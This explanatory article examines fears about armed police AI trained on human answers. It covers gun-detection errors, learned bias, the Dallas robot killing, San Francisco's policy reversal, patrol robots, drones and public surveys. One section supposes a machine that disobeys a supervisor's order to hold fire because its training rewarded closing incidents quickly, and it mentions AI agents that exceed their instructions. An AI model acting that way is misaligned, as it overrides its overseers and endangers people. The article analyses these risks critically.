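# Fears that a police AI trained on human answers could turn to lethal force

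## What exactly is the fear?

Many people fear that a police machine trained on people's answers about when force is right could end up killing the people it should protect. Police forces in several countries work with robots and drones, and AI companies train models on people's judgements about what is right, wrong, helpful or harmful. There is no public record of any police force deploying a machine that combines the two, and some parts of the fear are better supported than others.

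"Police AI" here means any AI system that advises, directs or carries out police work, including robots on patrol and software that ranks emergency calls.

### A man holding something

Suppose a city police department buys a wheeled patrol machine with cameras, a loudspeaker, a Taser and a gun. To teach it when to use them, the manufacturer paid several thousand people to read short accounts of police encounters and say what the officer should have done. It then trained the machine's AI model on these human answers until the model's choices resembled the ones people approved of. At two in the morning the machine turns into a side street, where a man is standing beside a parked car. He is holding a dark object, which is a phone. A recorded voice orders him to put it down, but he is wearing earphones and doesn't react.

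The machine can wait, repeat the order, call an officer, or fire the Taser or the gun, but it can't walk up to the person and take hold of his arm. Christof Heyns, then a special rapporteur on unlawful killings, wrote in a 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly that unmanned systems generally leave no room for capturing a person instead of using force.

Firing the gun would be lethal force, meaning force likely to kill or cause serious injury. The Taser is a "less-lethal" weapon. *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019) defines these as weapons whose expected or reasonably foreseeable use carries a lower risk of death or serious injury than the use of firearms. The guidance avoids the word "non-lethal" because any weapon can kill. A Taser, for example, could kill someone standing on a wall by making them fall. Heyns worried about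 the label "less-lethal" too, because officers who think of a weapon that way may stop asking whether the situation calls for that much force at all. Under the UN definition, pointing a weapon at a person as a threat is already a use of force, so the patrol machine has used force on the man once it aims the Taser at him to make him obey.

It also matters who decides to fire. The machine is remote-controlled if an officer at the station watches the video and fires it from there, and autonomous if it selects the man and fires without a human deciding to shoot him. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) makes much the same distinction, treating weapons as autonomous if they apply force on the basis of sensor inputs "rather than an immediate human command".

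Many real designs would probably fall in between. The machine might send the officer a picture of a man with a red box around an object, the word "handgun" and a button marked "approve". This would satisfy a rule that a named person must authorise each use of force. But the software has already selected the man and described him, and the officer may have very little time to disagree. UN Human Rights defines an imminent threat as one expected within a split second or, at most, several seconds.

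### Error, faithful copying and going rogue

People who say that a police AI might "go rogue" can mean at least three different things, any of which could get the man with the phone killed.

One is plain error, in which the image software labels the phone as a gun. Most of the people who supplied the answers think an officer may shoot an armed man who refuses to drop his weapon, so the system applies a defensible judgement to a false fact. Engineers know this confusion well. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) describes software that looks for guns in security-camera footage by combining the object's appearance with the posture of the person holding it. Using both improved the results in every test, but according to the paper, phones, keys and wallets may still be an important source of false alarms.

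The opposite mistake is to miss a real gun. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) attributes such misses to hands covering the weapon, shadows, and poor image quality. Setting a given piece of software to report fewer phones as guns will usually also make it miss more real guns.

When guns are rare, false alarms are a bigger problem than the accuracy figures suggest. Suppose the machine passes 10,000 people holding some object, and ten of them have a gun. If its software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a hundred of everybody else, it will raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them for people without a gun. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds wherever guns are rare among the things people carry. Overlooking this effect is called the base rate fallacy. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021), a review of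 automation in policing, lists the fallacy among the problems that come with scale.

Software can also identify every object correctly and still misread the situation. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a hypothetical case in which a police drone searches an abandoned building where a group is playing airsoft, a game with replica guns. A woman shoots at a man with a rifle, and the drone fires a Taser at her. An April 2026 opinion piece in the online outlet Observer gives the example of a man pulling hard at a car door, who may be a thief or the owner. Human officers misread such scenes too, as the airsoft paper points out, so judging the machine requires comparing its error rate with that of officers in similar encounters. The Observer piece argues that an armed police robot must be proven several times better than a human officer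 in real conditions.

The machine can also fail by copying people faithfully. In this case, the software correctly identifies the phone, but many of the people who supplied the answers thought that a man who ignores two orders deserves a shock, and some were quicker to think so when he was described as young and Black. The model has learned this from them, so the machine fires the Taser without any malfunction. A tester who compared its decisions with new answers from similar people would score it highly, because those answers would have the same fault.

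Human officers make bad judgements too, but Adensamer and Klausner argue that a machine's can affect far more people. They contrast the "retail bias" of one person with the "wholesale bias" of a system that everyone in an organisation must use. Suppose a caseworker unconsciously favours people with asymmetrical eyebrows. At twelve cases a day over 250 working days, this bias affects about 3,000 people a year, some of whom may manage to get a different caseworker. If software with the same bias is used by ten caseworkers at each of thirty offices, it can affect 900,000 people a year, who have no practical way to avoid it. A police department that installs one model in all its patrol machines runs the same risk.

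In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model has made an error or faithfully copied people's answers. "Is that a gun?" has a correct answer, but "Does this person look like a threat in this image?" asks for an impression, and a model trained on people's impressions will return something like them. The second question comes from *FairLens* (2026), a fairness test for models that interpret pictures. Prejudice may even show up as a factual mistake. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), an older model called mPLUG-Owl wrongly identified a handgun in a picture of a Black man and a knife in a picture of a white woman. Two pictures prove very little about models in general, but they show why an investigator might struggle to tell which failure had occurred.

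Going rogue, in the strict sense, means acting against the instructions or limits set by the people in charge. An example would be a machine that fires even though its software has labelled the phone correctly, the human answers favour patience, and a supervisor has ordered it to hold back. The machine needn't be malicious or conscious to do this. The manufacturer might have rewarded the model during training for closing incidents quickly, and shooting the man closes the incident sooner than obeying an order to wait. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers or the public intended. A misaligned machine needn't go rogue, since its aims and its orders may happen to agree for years.

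One disobeyed order also does not amount to loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses that term only for a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. If the supervisor cuts the power after the first shot, the machine has gone rogue, but the department still has control of it. Cutting the power comes too late to help the man, but it protects other people on the street.

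AI safety specialists already treat these as separate problems. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the international report discusses unreliable systems and loss of control under different headings, though it classes both as malfunctions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates defining a system's purpose from checking that the system meets its specification. A patrol machine that faithfully copies a bad rule could pass that check, because the fault is in the purpose someone gave it.

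The three fears call for different remedies. Better cameras and more testing reduce error but don't fix a bad rule. An off switch helps against a machine that disobeys, if the switch works and someone is watching. It is almost useless against a machine that faithfully copies human answers, because the people holding the switch may see nothing wrong. Some deaths would fit none of these fears. A weapon could misfire, an intruder could take over the controls, or a police chief could order the machine to fire on a peaceful crowd and it could obey.

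### Four claims inside one fear

The fear also bundles together several predictions, and they call for different kinds of evidence:

1. *Police will give machines force.* This is a prediction about what departments buy and permit.
2. *Human answers will teach the machines wrongly.* Researchers can test this by looking at the answers, and at what models learn from them.
3. *The machines will escape control.* The evidence here comes from how AI systems behave when their instructions get in the way of a task.
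4. *Nobody will answer for the deaths.* This depends on courts, police departments and manufacturers more than on the technology.

Not everyone who expects police to arm robots fears it. Ivan Sun, a criminologist at the University of Delaware, told a scientific conference "It's coming" when discussing robots that use force, according to The News International's *AI-powered police robots to fight crime by 2028*. The law review article *Policing Police Robots* also predicts that some future police robots will be intelligent machines able to use legitimate coercive force. It describes possible benefits, since officers could stay out of danger and suspects may suffer fewer injuries during arrests. Guariglia (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, argues in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that lawmakers should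 stop police from arming robots.

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, sets out the dispute over whether using machines would lead police to use more force or less. An officer at a safe distance might use an irritant spray where an officer on the spot would have drawn a gun. But an officer who sees a figure on a screen may use force more readily than one who is facing a person. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger is an empirical question. The same argument applies to remote-controlled machines without AI. Some critics of autonomous weapons would accept a remote-controlled one in extreme cases. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, wrote in 2016 that killing by remote-controlled robot might be appropriate in certain extraordinary situations where lethal force is justified. Heyns was more doubtful about remote control, and thought autonomy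 would make matters worse. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* quotes him as saying that machines under distant human control "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as using minimum force and helping people in need.

Amnesty International's argument against all autonomous police weapons combines the claims about teaching and control. A machine that follows rules fixed in advance can't keep reassessing an encounter as an officer must, for example when the man takes out an earphone and turns round. A machine that adapts to such cues becomes unpredictable, and Amnesty concludes that this puts it beyond meaningful human control. Training on human answers is an attempt to build the adaptable kind, so this objection applies to it. But the argument is incomplete, because human officers also adapt to cues and nobody can fully predict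 them either. If unpredictability is tolerable in an officer but not in a machine, there must be another reason, perhaps that the officer understands what other people intend, or that a court can punish him.

The last claim is about punishment. Amnesty International, borrowing a phrase from Heyns, warns of an "accountability vacuum" because human rights law binds states and individuals, and a machine is neither. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm that no human foresaw or controlled, so blaming any one person seems unfair. Suppose the patrol machine kills the man. The supervisor gave no order to fire, the manufacturer can point to thousands of reasonable-looking answers, and the people who gave those answers were judging stories on a screen. It is debatable whether the gap is real or only convenient for those involved. A legislature could decide beforehand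 that the department pays compensation and the chief is held responsible, whatever the software did.

The full scenario requires all four claims to be true, which makes it less likely than any one of them. A death requires far less, because even an unarmed patrol machine could mistake the same phone for a gun and radio two officers that an armed man is refusing orders. The officers would arrive armed and expecting a gun, and they might kill him even though no machine had used force.

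Another reason to examine the parts before anyone combines them is that some are already in use. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) describes robots that find missing people, reach barricaded suspects, collect evidence and, "in rare instances", deploy force. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, have exceeded their instructions in settings outside policing. People disagree about how soon anyone might combine these technologies. Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, insists that the danger is neither science fiction nor premature. The Observer piece reports a shared principle from Dubai to New York that robots observe and humans decide. It describes keeping today's police robots unarmed as a conscious choice by developers and operators, who could choose differently.

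## How close are police to machines that use force?

In July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, killed a man with a robot that officers controlled throughout. There is still no public record of a police machine choosing a person and using force on its own. The robots and drones that police use in 2026 mostly carry cameras, but the Dallas case shows that officers can quickly turn an ordinary robot into a weapon.

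### The Dallas robot

On the evening of 7 July 2016, Army Reserve veteran Micah Xavier Johnson opened fire on police in Dallas at the end of a protest against police shootings of Black men. He killed five officers and wounded nine more, along with two civilians. Police cornered him on the second floor of a community college. CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) reports that a 45-minute gun battle and two hours of negotiation followed. Johnson laughed at the negotiators and said he wanted to kill more people.

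Police chief David Brown told his SWAT team, which handles sieges, to find a way to stop Johnson without putting another officer in the line of fire. *Standoff* (Thompson, 2020) describes how Jeremy Borchardt, who specialised in blasting through doors and walls, went through the options with his colleagues. Tear gas would probably bring Johnson out shooting, and many officers had no gas masks with them. Firing heavy rifles through the wall meant shooting blind in a building that might still have students and teachers inside. One of the team's robots could hold a shotgun in its arm, but it moved so slowly that Johnson might destroy it before it fired.

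A bomb didn't need precise aim. The team had been using a borrowed robot to place small charges on doors, and Borchardt suggested sending in a robot with a much bigger charge. His sergeant, Josh Hertel, was appalled at first. The team normally measured its charges in grams, and Borchardt wanted a pound. Hertel feared that the shock wave would injure officers in the confined space, and that Johnson might escape if they pulled back to a safe distance. Borchardt answered that the department's orders allowed any available weapon once deadly force was justified. Hertel relented and told the team to start building the bomb and to ask an outside explosives expert how much to use.

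Brown made the final decision. He later said his officers had improvised the plan in 15 to 20 minutes. He had asked how much explosive they were using and told them, "Don't bring the building down." According to NDTV, he said this was his only guidance.

CNN identifies the robot as a Remotec Mark V-A1, a 790-pound bomb-disposal machine the department bought in 2008 for $151,000. The Washington Times (2016) names a different Remotec model, the F-5. Officers steered the robot to the other side of a wall from Johnson, with the explosive on its extended arm, and set off the charge. The blast killed him and slightly damaged the arm. Har and Lauer reported in *Police can now legally use killer robots* (2022) that a grand jury declined to charge the officers. Brown told CNN that he hadn't faced an ethical dilemma and would do it again.

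The Dallas robot was armed and remote-controlled, but it wasn't AI in any useful sense. *Regulating Police Robots* cites a common definition of robots as objects that sense the world, process what they sense and act on it, which is broad enough to include drones flown by a remote pilot. The Dallas robot had cameras and an arm, but officers identified Johnson, judged that he was still a threat, chose the route and triggered the explosion. No software classified him as dangerous, so the case offers no evidence about how a trained model would behave. It does show that police were willing to arm a machine within minutes when they thought it would save officers' lives.

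Police also used equipment that nobody had bought as a weapon. In 2016 The New Republic cited a report that the Pentagon had given nearly 500 bomb-disposal robots to US police forces. Har and Lauer describe two cases in Maine where police sent robots with explosives to blast open buildings during standoffs. In June 2018 a charge meant to knock down an outside wall brought down the roof of the house. The man inside was shot twice soon after the explosion but survived. In April 2020 a smaller charge blew off a door, and police shot the suspect dead when he came out and fired a weapon.

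### San Francisco's vote and its reversal

Dallas had no special rule for a robot carrying a bomb. San Francisco tried to write one in 2022, because a new California law required its police to get local approval for military-style equipment. The police department's first draft didn't say how officers could use their robots. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's legislature (the Board of Supervisors), proposed adding the sentence "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person."

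The department objected, and an amended sentence replaced the original. It allowed robots as a deadly force option when members of the public or officers were in imminent danger of death and that danger outweighed any other force option. Commanders first had to conclude that other kinds of force and attempts to calm the situation would not be enough. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations and the deputy chief of special operations could give permission. On 29 November the supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3.

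Two days later, in its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the department said that its robots were remote-controlled and had no weapons, and that it had no plans to fit guns to them. In an extreme case, a robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building and disorient or incapacitate an armed person inside. The department's rules classed such a charge as intermediate force, or as a higher type if it caused serious injury or death, so a commander would not know the class before using it. Har and Lauer report that the department had about a dozen working ground robots and had never used one to deliver explosives.

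By then the story had spread around the world. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a policing organisation, told its members that the press had "wildly distorted" it. PERF's *Controversy Over Police Robots in San Francisco, and More* (2022) quotes headlines about "killer police robots", the Terminator and RoboCop. PERF said the city had only kept a last resort for events such as mass shootings, under a rule "about as tightly controlled as any department's use of force policy can be". It conceded that officers would rarely have time to deploy a robot against an active shooter, but argued that police should still have the option ready. It compared failing to plan for such an attack with the failure of imagination before 9/11.

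PERF was right that RoboCop was a poor comparison, since the policy did not cover patrols or machines that make decisions. The phrase "killer police robots" was more accurate, because the policy did allow police to kill people with robots.

On 5 December the three supervisors who had voted against the policy joined dozens of protesters outside City Hall, some with signs reading "We all saw that movie… No Killer Robots." The next day the board banned the lethal use of robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) describes the vote as unanimous. *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* (Tu and Lindsay-Poland, 2022) says five supervisors changed sides and the ban passed by 8 to 3. These may be different votes, because the unanimous one was on the whole equipment policy,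 including the ban.

Tu and Lindsay-Poland had campaigned against the policy for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. Their objection applies whether or not the machines are autonomous. They argue that police policies focus on who may authorise a weapon rather than whether police should use it at all. They considered limiting permission to three ranks only "a perfunctory check". They also thought that killing from a distance would make lethal force more likely, in a city where police had killed Black people at 9.7 times the rate of white people between 2013 and 2021. The department had cited the mass shooting in Las Vegas to justify the policy, but Tu and Lindsay-Poland say questioning made clear that a lethal robot would not have been a safe or effective response there.

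The Dallas case partly supports their point about permission. The operation would probably have satisfied San Francisco's rule, since the chief approved it, lives were at risk, and the team had considered other options. Yet the only guidance the chief gave was to ask about the amount of explosive and give a warning about the building. A senior officer's approval shows who is responsible, but it doesn't guarantee much scrutiny. Even so, the rule would have stopped a junior officer from sending in a bomb on his own authority.

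Some people in policing doubted the idea for practical reasons. Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, told Har and Lauer that bombs can harm bystanders and buildings, so there are often better options when lethal force is necessary. Oakland's police had wanted to put shotguns on robots, but after public opposition they settled for pepper spray, a less-lethal weapon.

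### Robots on patrol in 2026

The robots that police forces present to the public are mostly used for surveillance. In October 2025 Dubai Police introduced a patrol robot at the Global Village entertainment complex. According to Observer, it moves through crowds by itself and sends all-round video to a control centre. Companies often call such robots "autonomous" because nobody steers them, whether or not they can use force. The Dubai robot is unarmed. Dubai's government wants robots to make up 25% of its security force by 2030, according to Singh's *Humanoids in uniform*.

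In January 2026 a robot began directing traffic at a busy junction in Wuhu, China. The News International also reports humanoid robots controlling traffic at China's borders, and a crowd-control robot with all-round vision in a Thai police department. The newspaper mentions no weapons on any of these robots and doesn't say how much they do without an operator. Crowd control can involve force, so the Thai robot's job is closer to what people fear than directing traffic is.

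Police in Nottinghamshire, England, are testing an unarmed robot dog for armed sieges and hostage situations. It goes in first to show officers what is inside, and the officers make every decision about force. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in North America use Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). These units do the same kind of work as the team in Dallas. Spot is a scouting machine, usually steered by an operator, but the robot used in Dallas wasn't built as a weapon either.

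Patrol robots have a poor record in the United States. Proof News, a nonprofit news outlet, found at least 21 deployments of security robots at public and private sites since 2015 and confirmed that at least 13 had ended. It published the results with 404 Media as *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. Most of the contracts were for Knightscope robots, which move autonomously and carry cameras.

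One such robot patrolled the Times Square subway station in New York at night until its trial expired in 2024. Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year trial in a downtown park after less than ten months, because the robot had identified no crimes and led to no tickets or arrests. At San Antonio's airport, a Knightscope robot had trouble scanning badges and finding its way around. Salem, Oregon, used three robots from another company, Daxbot, to deter trespassing in a parking garage and share data with police. Complaints about the garage fell sharply, but a police sergeant couldn't tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices had caused the drop. The city ended the trial, citing a lack of money.

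Several contracts for patrol robots were cancelled because the robots couldn't do unarmed work well enough, which makes it hard to believe that patrol robots are steadily advancing towards armed duty. The cancellations don't show that better robots will fail, and Salem's may have worked. An unarmed robot can also hurt people. In 2016 a Knightscope robot ran over a toddler's foot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley. The company said the robot had swerved to avoid the boy and that he ran backwards into it.

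### Drones, and who might arm them

Police have had more success with drones. In a "drone as first responder" programme, a drone waits in a charging dock, often on a roof, and flies to an emergency call before officers arrive. Skydio, a US manufacturer, supplies more than 1,500 public-safety customers. The Polish technology site Spider's Web describes the system in *Policjant jeszcze jedzie, a dron już patrzy. To przyszłość interwencji* (2026). A drone can be in the air about 20 seconds after a dispatcher picks a call. Software helps plot the route and avoid obstacles, and an operator supervises from a command centre. The drones are unarmed but carry a camera that sends live pictures to the people handling the call.

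Police drones can make a shooting less likely. In Redmond, Washington, someone reported three teenagers in balaclavas waving what looked like rifles. A drone got there first, and its operators saw that the boys were holding airsoft replicas. Officers learned this while still driving. The call could have led to the kind of mistake that would kill the man with the phone, and a person watching through a camera helped prevent it. Spider's Web reports that drones in Redmond arrive in 1 minute 33 seconds on average and beat officers to the scene on more than 80% of flights.

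In November 2026 the company Axon announced a deal worth about $1.2 billion that would raise its stake in Skydio from about 15% to 37%. The deal would also make Axon the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada, as Roebuck reported in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (2026). Axon makes the Taser, so the leading maker of police stun weapons would also sell one of the most widely used police drones. Axon intends to combine the drones with its body cameras, dispatch software and analysis systems, and Spider's Web reports no plan to arm them.

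In its 2020 principles, the drone maker Skydio promised, "We will not put weapons on our drones", and said it would oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 15 June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, told the podcast Decoder that he had "gotten some things wrong" on this subject. He confirmed that the US Army had experimented with grenade droppers on Skydio drones, and said it was not the company's place to tell the military what it could do. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) reports that the no-weapons promise was still on Skydio's website, and that a human operator released the grenades in the Army's tests. Bry did not directly withdraw the promise to oppose fully autonomous weapons.

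Bry mainly argued that red lines drive away responsible customers, while adversaries and terrorists ignore a supplier's terms anyway. DroneXL considers this a real argument, though a convenient one for a defence contractor. The argument is weaker for police, because a US police department might well obey a supplier's terms, and a ban in the contract could then prevent some uses of force.

Bry was answering a question about the military, and his remarks don't show that Skydio wants to arm police drones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) still took them as a warning. It argues that military technology tends to reach the police, and that whether US police arm drones currently depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on laws. Bry's change of position supports the second point, since he gave up a public commitment in an interview, without a vote or a public hearing.

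Schools may get armed drones before police do. In June 2026 EFF reported that the company Campus Guardian Angel would test its drones in schools in Georgia and Florida that autumn. The drones are designed to swarm around a suspected shooter, distract and crash into him, and fire irritants at him. The irritants are less-lethal weapons, and crashing into someone at speed is also a use of force. EFF doesn't say whether the drones are remote-controlled or autonomous.

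According to EFF, the company's demonstrations mostly show drones crashing into motionless mannequins in controlled conditions. A real attacker would move, and might shoot at a small drone while pupils were running away behind it. But an attacker may be killing people every minute, so even an unreliable distraction could save lives if it arrived before the police. A realistic test is still needed. Axon also planned to stop school shootings with Taser-carrying drones, but it paused development a few years earlier after a national backlash. The ban Guariglia wants on armed police machines would cover drones as well as robots.

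### Will humans keep deciding?

In February 2026, Ivan Sun predicted at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Arizona that robots will use force. He began with the bomb robots that police already have. He said future machines could survive being shot or stabbed and chase suspects over long distances without tiring. He expects robots to assist officers rather than replace them, and he thinks this would make dangerous operations safer. The News International reports that patrol robots with AI may arrive within two years, but the poor record of US patrol robots is a reason to doubt that date.

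According to Observer, the opposing view, that robots observe and humans decide, is based on the limits of current AI. The language models in many systems have no grounded understanding of the physical world. A person lying on the pavement at three in the morning might be drunk, unconscious or the victim of an assault. These cases can look identical on camera, but each needs a different response. A chatbot's confident mistake is tolerable if someone reviews the output, but a police robot's mistake may injure someone before anyone can review it.

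The two views are more compatible than they sound, because Sun could be right that police robots will use force even if no machine ever chooses its own target. In Dallas, humans made every decision, and police still used a robot to kill a man. The counter-view also treats keeping robots unarmed and keeping humans in charge of them as a single limit, but a police force could arm its robots and still keep humans in charge.

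Staff shortages put pressure on the second limit. Singh, a police lieutenant, reports a national survey in which 87% of US police agencies were not fully staffed. He wants humanoid robots to do low-risk work such as taking minor reports and directing traffic, while officers handle serious incidents. The same shortage affects drone fleets. At a conference of police technology staff, Bry said that a network of 168 drones with one operator each would need "a gymnasium full of people", according to Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026). He proposes letting software fly the drones while each operator manages missions. This makes sense for drones that only carry cameras, but if police later put a Taser on one, the person approving each shot might also be watching several other emergencies.

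## What do the public, the press and policymakers say about it?

No published poll seems to have asked people about an armed police machine that learned right and wrong from human answers. The closest surveys cover either police AI that uses no force or military weapons, and in both cases support drops when a machine decides without a human. People also tell researchers they worry about mistakes, bias and police who blame the software. Headlines about rogue robots give a different impression of what worries people.

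### What people in the UK accept

CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers opinion on police AI in the most detail. CENTRIC, a security research centre in Sheffield, England, surveyed 10,114 people across the UK between April and June 2025, using an online panel that included teenagers aged 14 and over. Of those surveyed, 61.3% supported police use of AI, 19.1% opposed it and the rest were neutral.

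People were warier when the AI had more power. While 54.9% trusted the police to use AI to support their own decisions, only 36.0% trusted AI to make policing decisions by itself, 39.7% distrusted it, and about a quarter were neutral. Sheffield Hallam University's press release, *National consultation reveals public support for AI in policing* (2025), leads with the 60% who support police AI. It could also have led with the finding that only about a third of people trust AI to make policing decisions by itself.

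CENTRIC also described 32 uses of AI in policing and security and asked people how acceptable each one was, how much they trusted it, and how closely an independent body should monitor it. Acceptance was highest, at 62.4%, for identifying people who sexually exploit children, and lowest, at 27.4%, for a system that answers 999 emergency calls and decides whether to send officers. A wrong decision by such a system could leave someone to die, even though it uses no weapon. Trust was highest for buying police uniforms (54.5%), where a mistake does little harm, and nearly as high for protecting a child from sexual exploitation (53.2%).

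None of the 32 scenarios includes a machine that uses force, but two resemble the patrol machine in other ways. One is a robot "community policing officer" that patrols by itself and contacts the emergency services if it sees trouble, and the other is a fleet of self-driving police vehicles that report suspicious activity. CENTRIC lists autonomous patrol robots among the uses with low public acceptance and high risk. People who dislike a robot that can only call for help would probably dislike one with a Taser even more, but the survey didn't cover this. In another scenario, officers wear smart glasses and stop and search people the AI has flagged, so its mistakes would lead officers to stop the wrong people.

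People's biggest worry was that "police pass the blame to AI if something goes wrong", followed by errors and bias affecting particular groups. They worried less about mistakes that might affect themselves. Three-quarters (75.5%) wanted a compulsory accountability process before police deploy an AI system, and fewer than 20% thought there was already enough accountability.

CENTRIC asked people about five measures that might build trust. Effective accountability did best, but only 40.0% said it would give them considerable or very high trust. Explaining the AI and justifying its use did worst, at 30.4%. If a patrol machine killed someone, explaining why it fired might therefore reassure fewer people than showing that somebody would be held accountable.

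The survey also covered training, but in relation to personal information, not moral judgements. Of the respondents, 39.6% were unwilling to provide their own data to train police AI, and 9.3% were very willing. The survey doesn't show whether people would trust a machine more if it had learned from the public's answers, or less because they doubt the public's judgement.

### What people imagine when they see a robot

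For *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (2023), Marcu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 17 US residents in the summer and autumn of 2020. The participants described their worries in their own words, whereas most survey questions make people choose from answers written by researchers. They saw photographs of a Knightscope patrol robot edited into five places, including an airport, a playground and a residential street. None had knowingly met a security robot, so they described what they imagined, and some imagined one with a Taser or a gun.

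Films had clearly influenced the people Marcu and colleagues studied. RoboCop came up, and one woman said she hoped robots would never think for themselves, because in films that "always ends in a bad situation". But most of their fears were less like film plots. People who pictured the robot in control worried about errors, while those who pictured a human in control worried about that person's agenda. They also worried about not knowing whether the robot or a human was in control.

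One participant feared that someone could program a robot to target Black people, and thought of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man whom three white men chased and shot while he was jogging. Another would not trust immigration officers or the local police with such a robot. A third said his biggest fear was "what if it malfunctions and targets me for no particular reason?" He had in mind a robot that recorded him or called the police, and said he would be more afraid of one that could physically detain people.

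Some of the women saw an advantage in robot guards over human ones, whom they already had reason to fear. One said she would feel safer with a machine than with a male guard in a dark car park, because the machine would have no bad intentions. Another said a robot searching her for weapons would have no desire to grope her.

Seventeen interviews can show which ideas people have, but not how common they are. The group included no Black participants and nobody over 64. The lack of Black participants is a serious gap, because Black Americans' experience of police violence was a major public issue at the time and several participants brought it up. The interviews took place during large protests against police killings, which may have made race and police violence more prominent in the answers.

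### Lethal force: the military evidence

The closest surveys on machines that kill are about war. Morning Consult polled 1,976 US adults on 25 February 2026 for a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (*Flash Survey*, 2026). It found that 79% thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. Only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them.

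The survey's phrase "any use of lethal force" would cover a police shooting, but the survey was about military AI. It took place during a public dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, although 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Autonomous weapons did not stand out among respondents' fears about AI, since 54% were "very concerned" about weapons that fire without human involvement and the same share were very concerned about AI that secretly monitors what people do online.

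*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a larger survey that distinguished lethal force from autonomy in military AI. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Some uses were lethal and some weren't, and the AI's role ranged from giving advice to acting alone.

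In every country, the least popular use was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Support fell most sharply when lethal force was combined with full autonomy. Even so, only the British average (3.89) was below the scale's midpoint of 4. The question described a defensive system on a battlefield, and Jungherr and colleagues expect stronger moral opposition to a weapon used to attack.

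The best predictor of support for military AI was thinking that AI in general benefits society. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to people's overall support score, but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think their country needs such weapons because its enemies will have them. That reason is much weaker for a police department, which isn't in an arms race with the public.

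An experiment can show what would change the preferences that polls like these record. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested three common objections to "killer robots": that they make mistakes, that nobody is held responsible for the deaths, and that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. In June 2022 they gave 999 US adults a story about an international force fighting insurgents in Nigeria. A commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village. He can send a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot picks the target, or an autonomous drone, whose software picks it. Participants said which he should use.

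Only 7% of people given no further information chose the autonomous drone over the remote-controlled one. A second group read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and their odds of choosing the autonomous one were twice as high. A third group read that the remote-controlled drone was somewhat more likely to make that mistake, and their odds were about ten times the second group's. Those odds correspond to roughly 13% and 60% choosing the autonomous drone. Giving it an even bigger advantage made no significant further difference.

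The initial dislike seems to come partly from assuming that machines make more mistakes. When Rosendorf and colleagues asked a separate sample of 300 people to guess the risk of hitting the wrong target, they put it at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the human-piloted one. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the human pilot, so fear of error can't fully explain the dislike.

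The other two objections, about accountability and dignity, mattered less. Participants told that both drones carried the same risk were no more likely to choose the autonomous one if they were also told that military officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. Participants who cared more about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many dropped this objection once it was the safer option. In another sample of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone and being killed by the other.

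The result on responsibility is hard to reconcile with the UK survey, where blame was the top concern. People may worry about blame and still choose the weapon they expect to kill fewer civilians. In the sample of 1,037, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, yet this belief didn't predict which drone people chose. The test of whether accountability matters was also weak, because it relied on a single sentence promising accountability, and participants may have doubted that the officers in the story would really face punishment.

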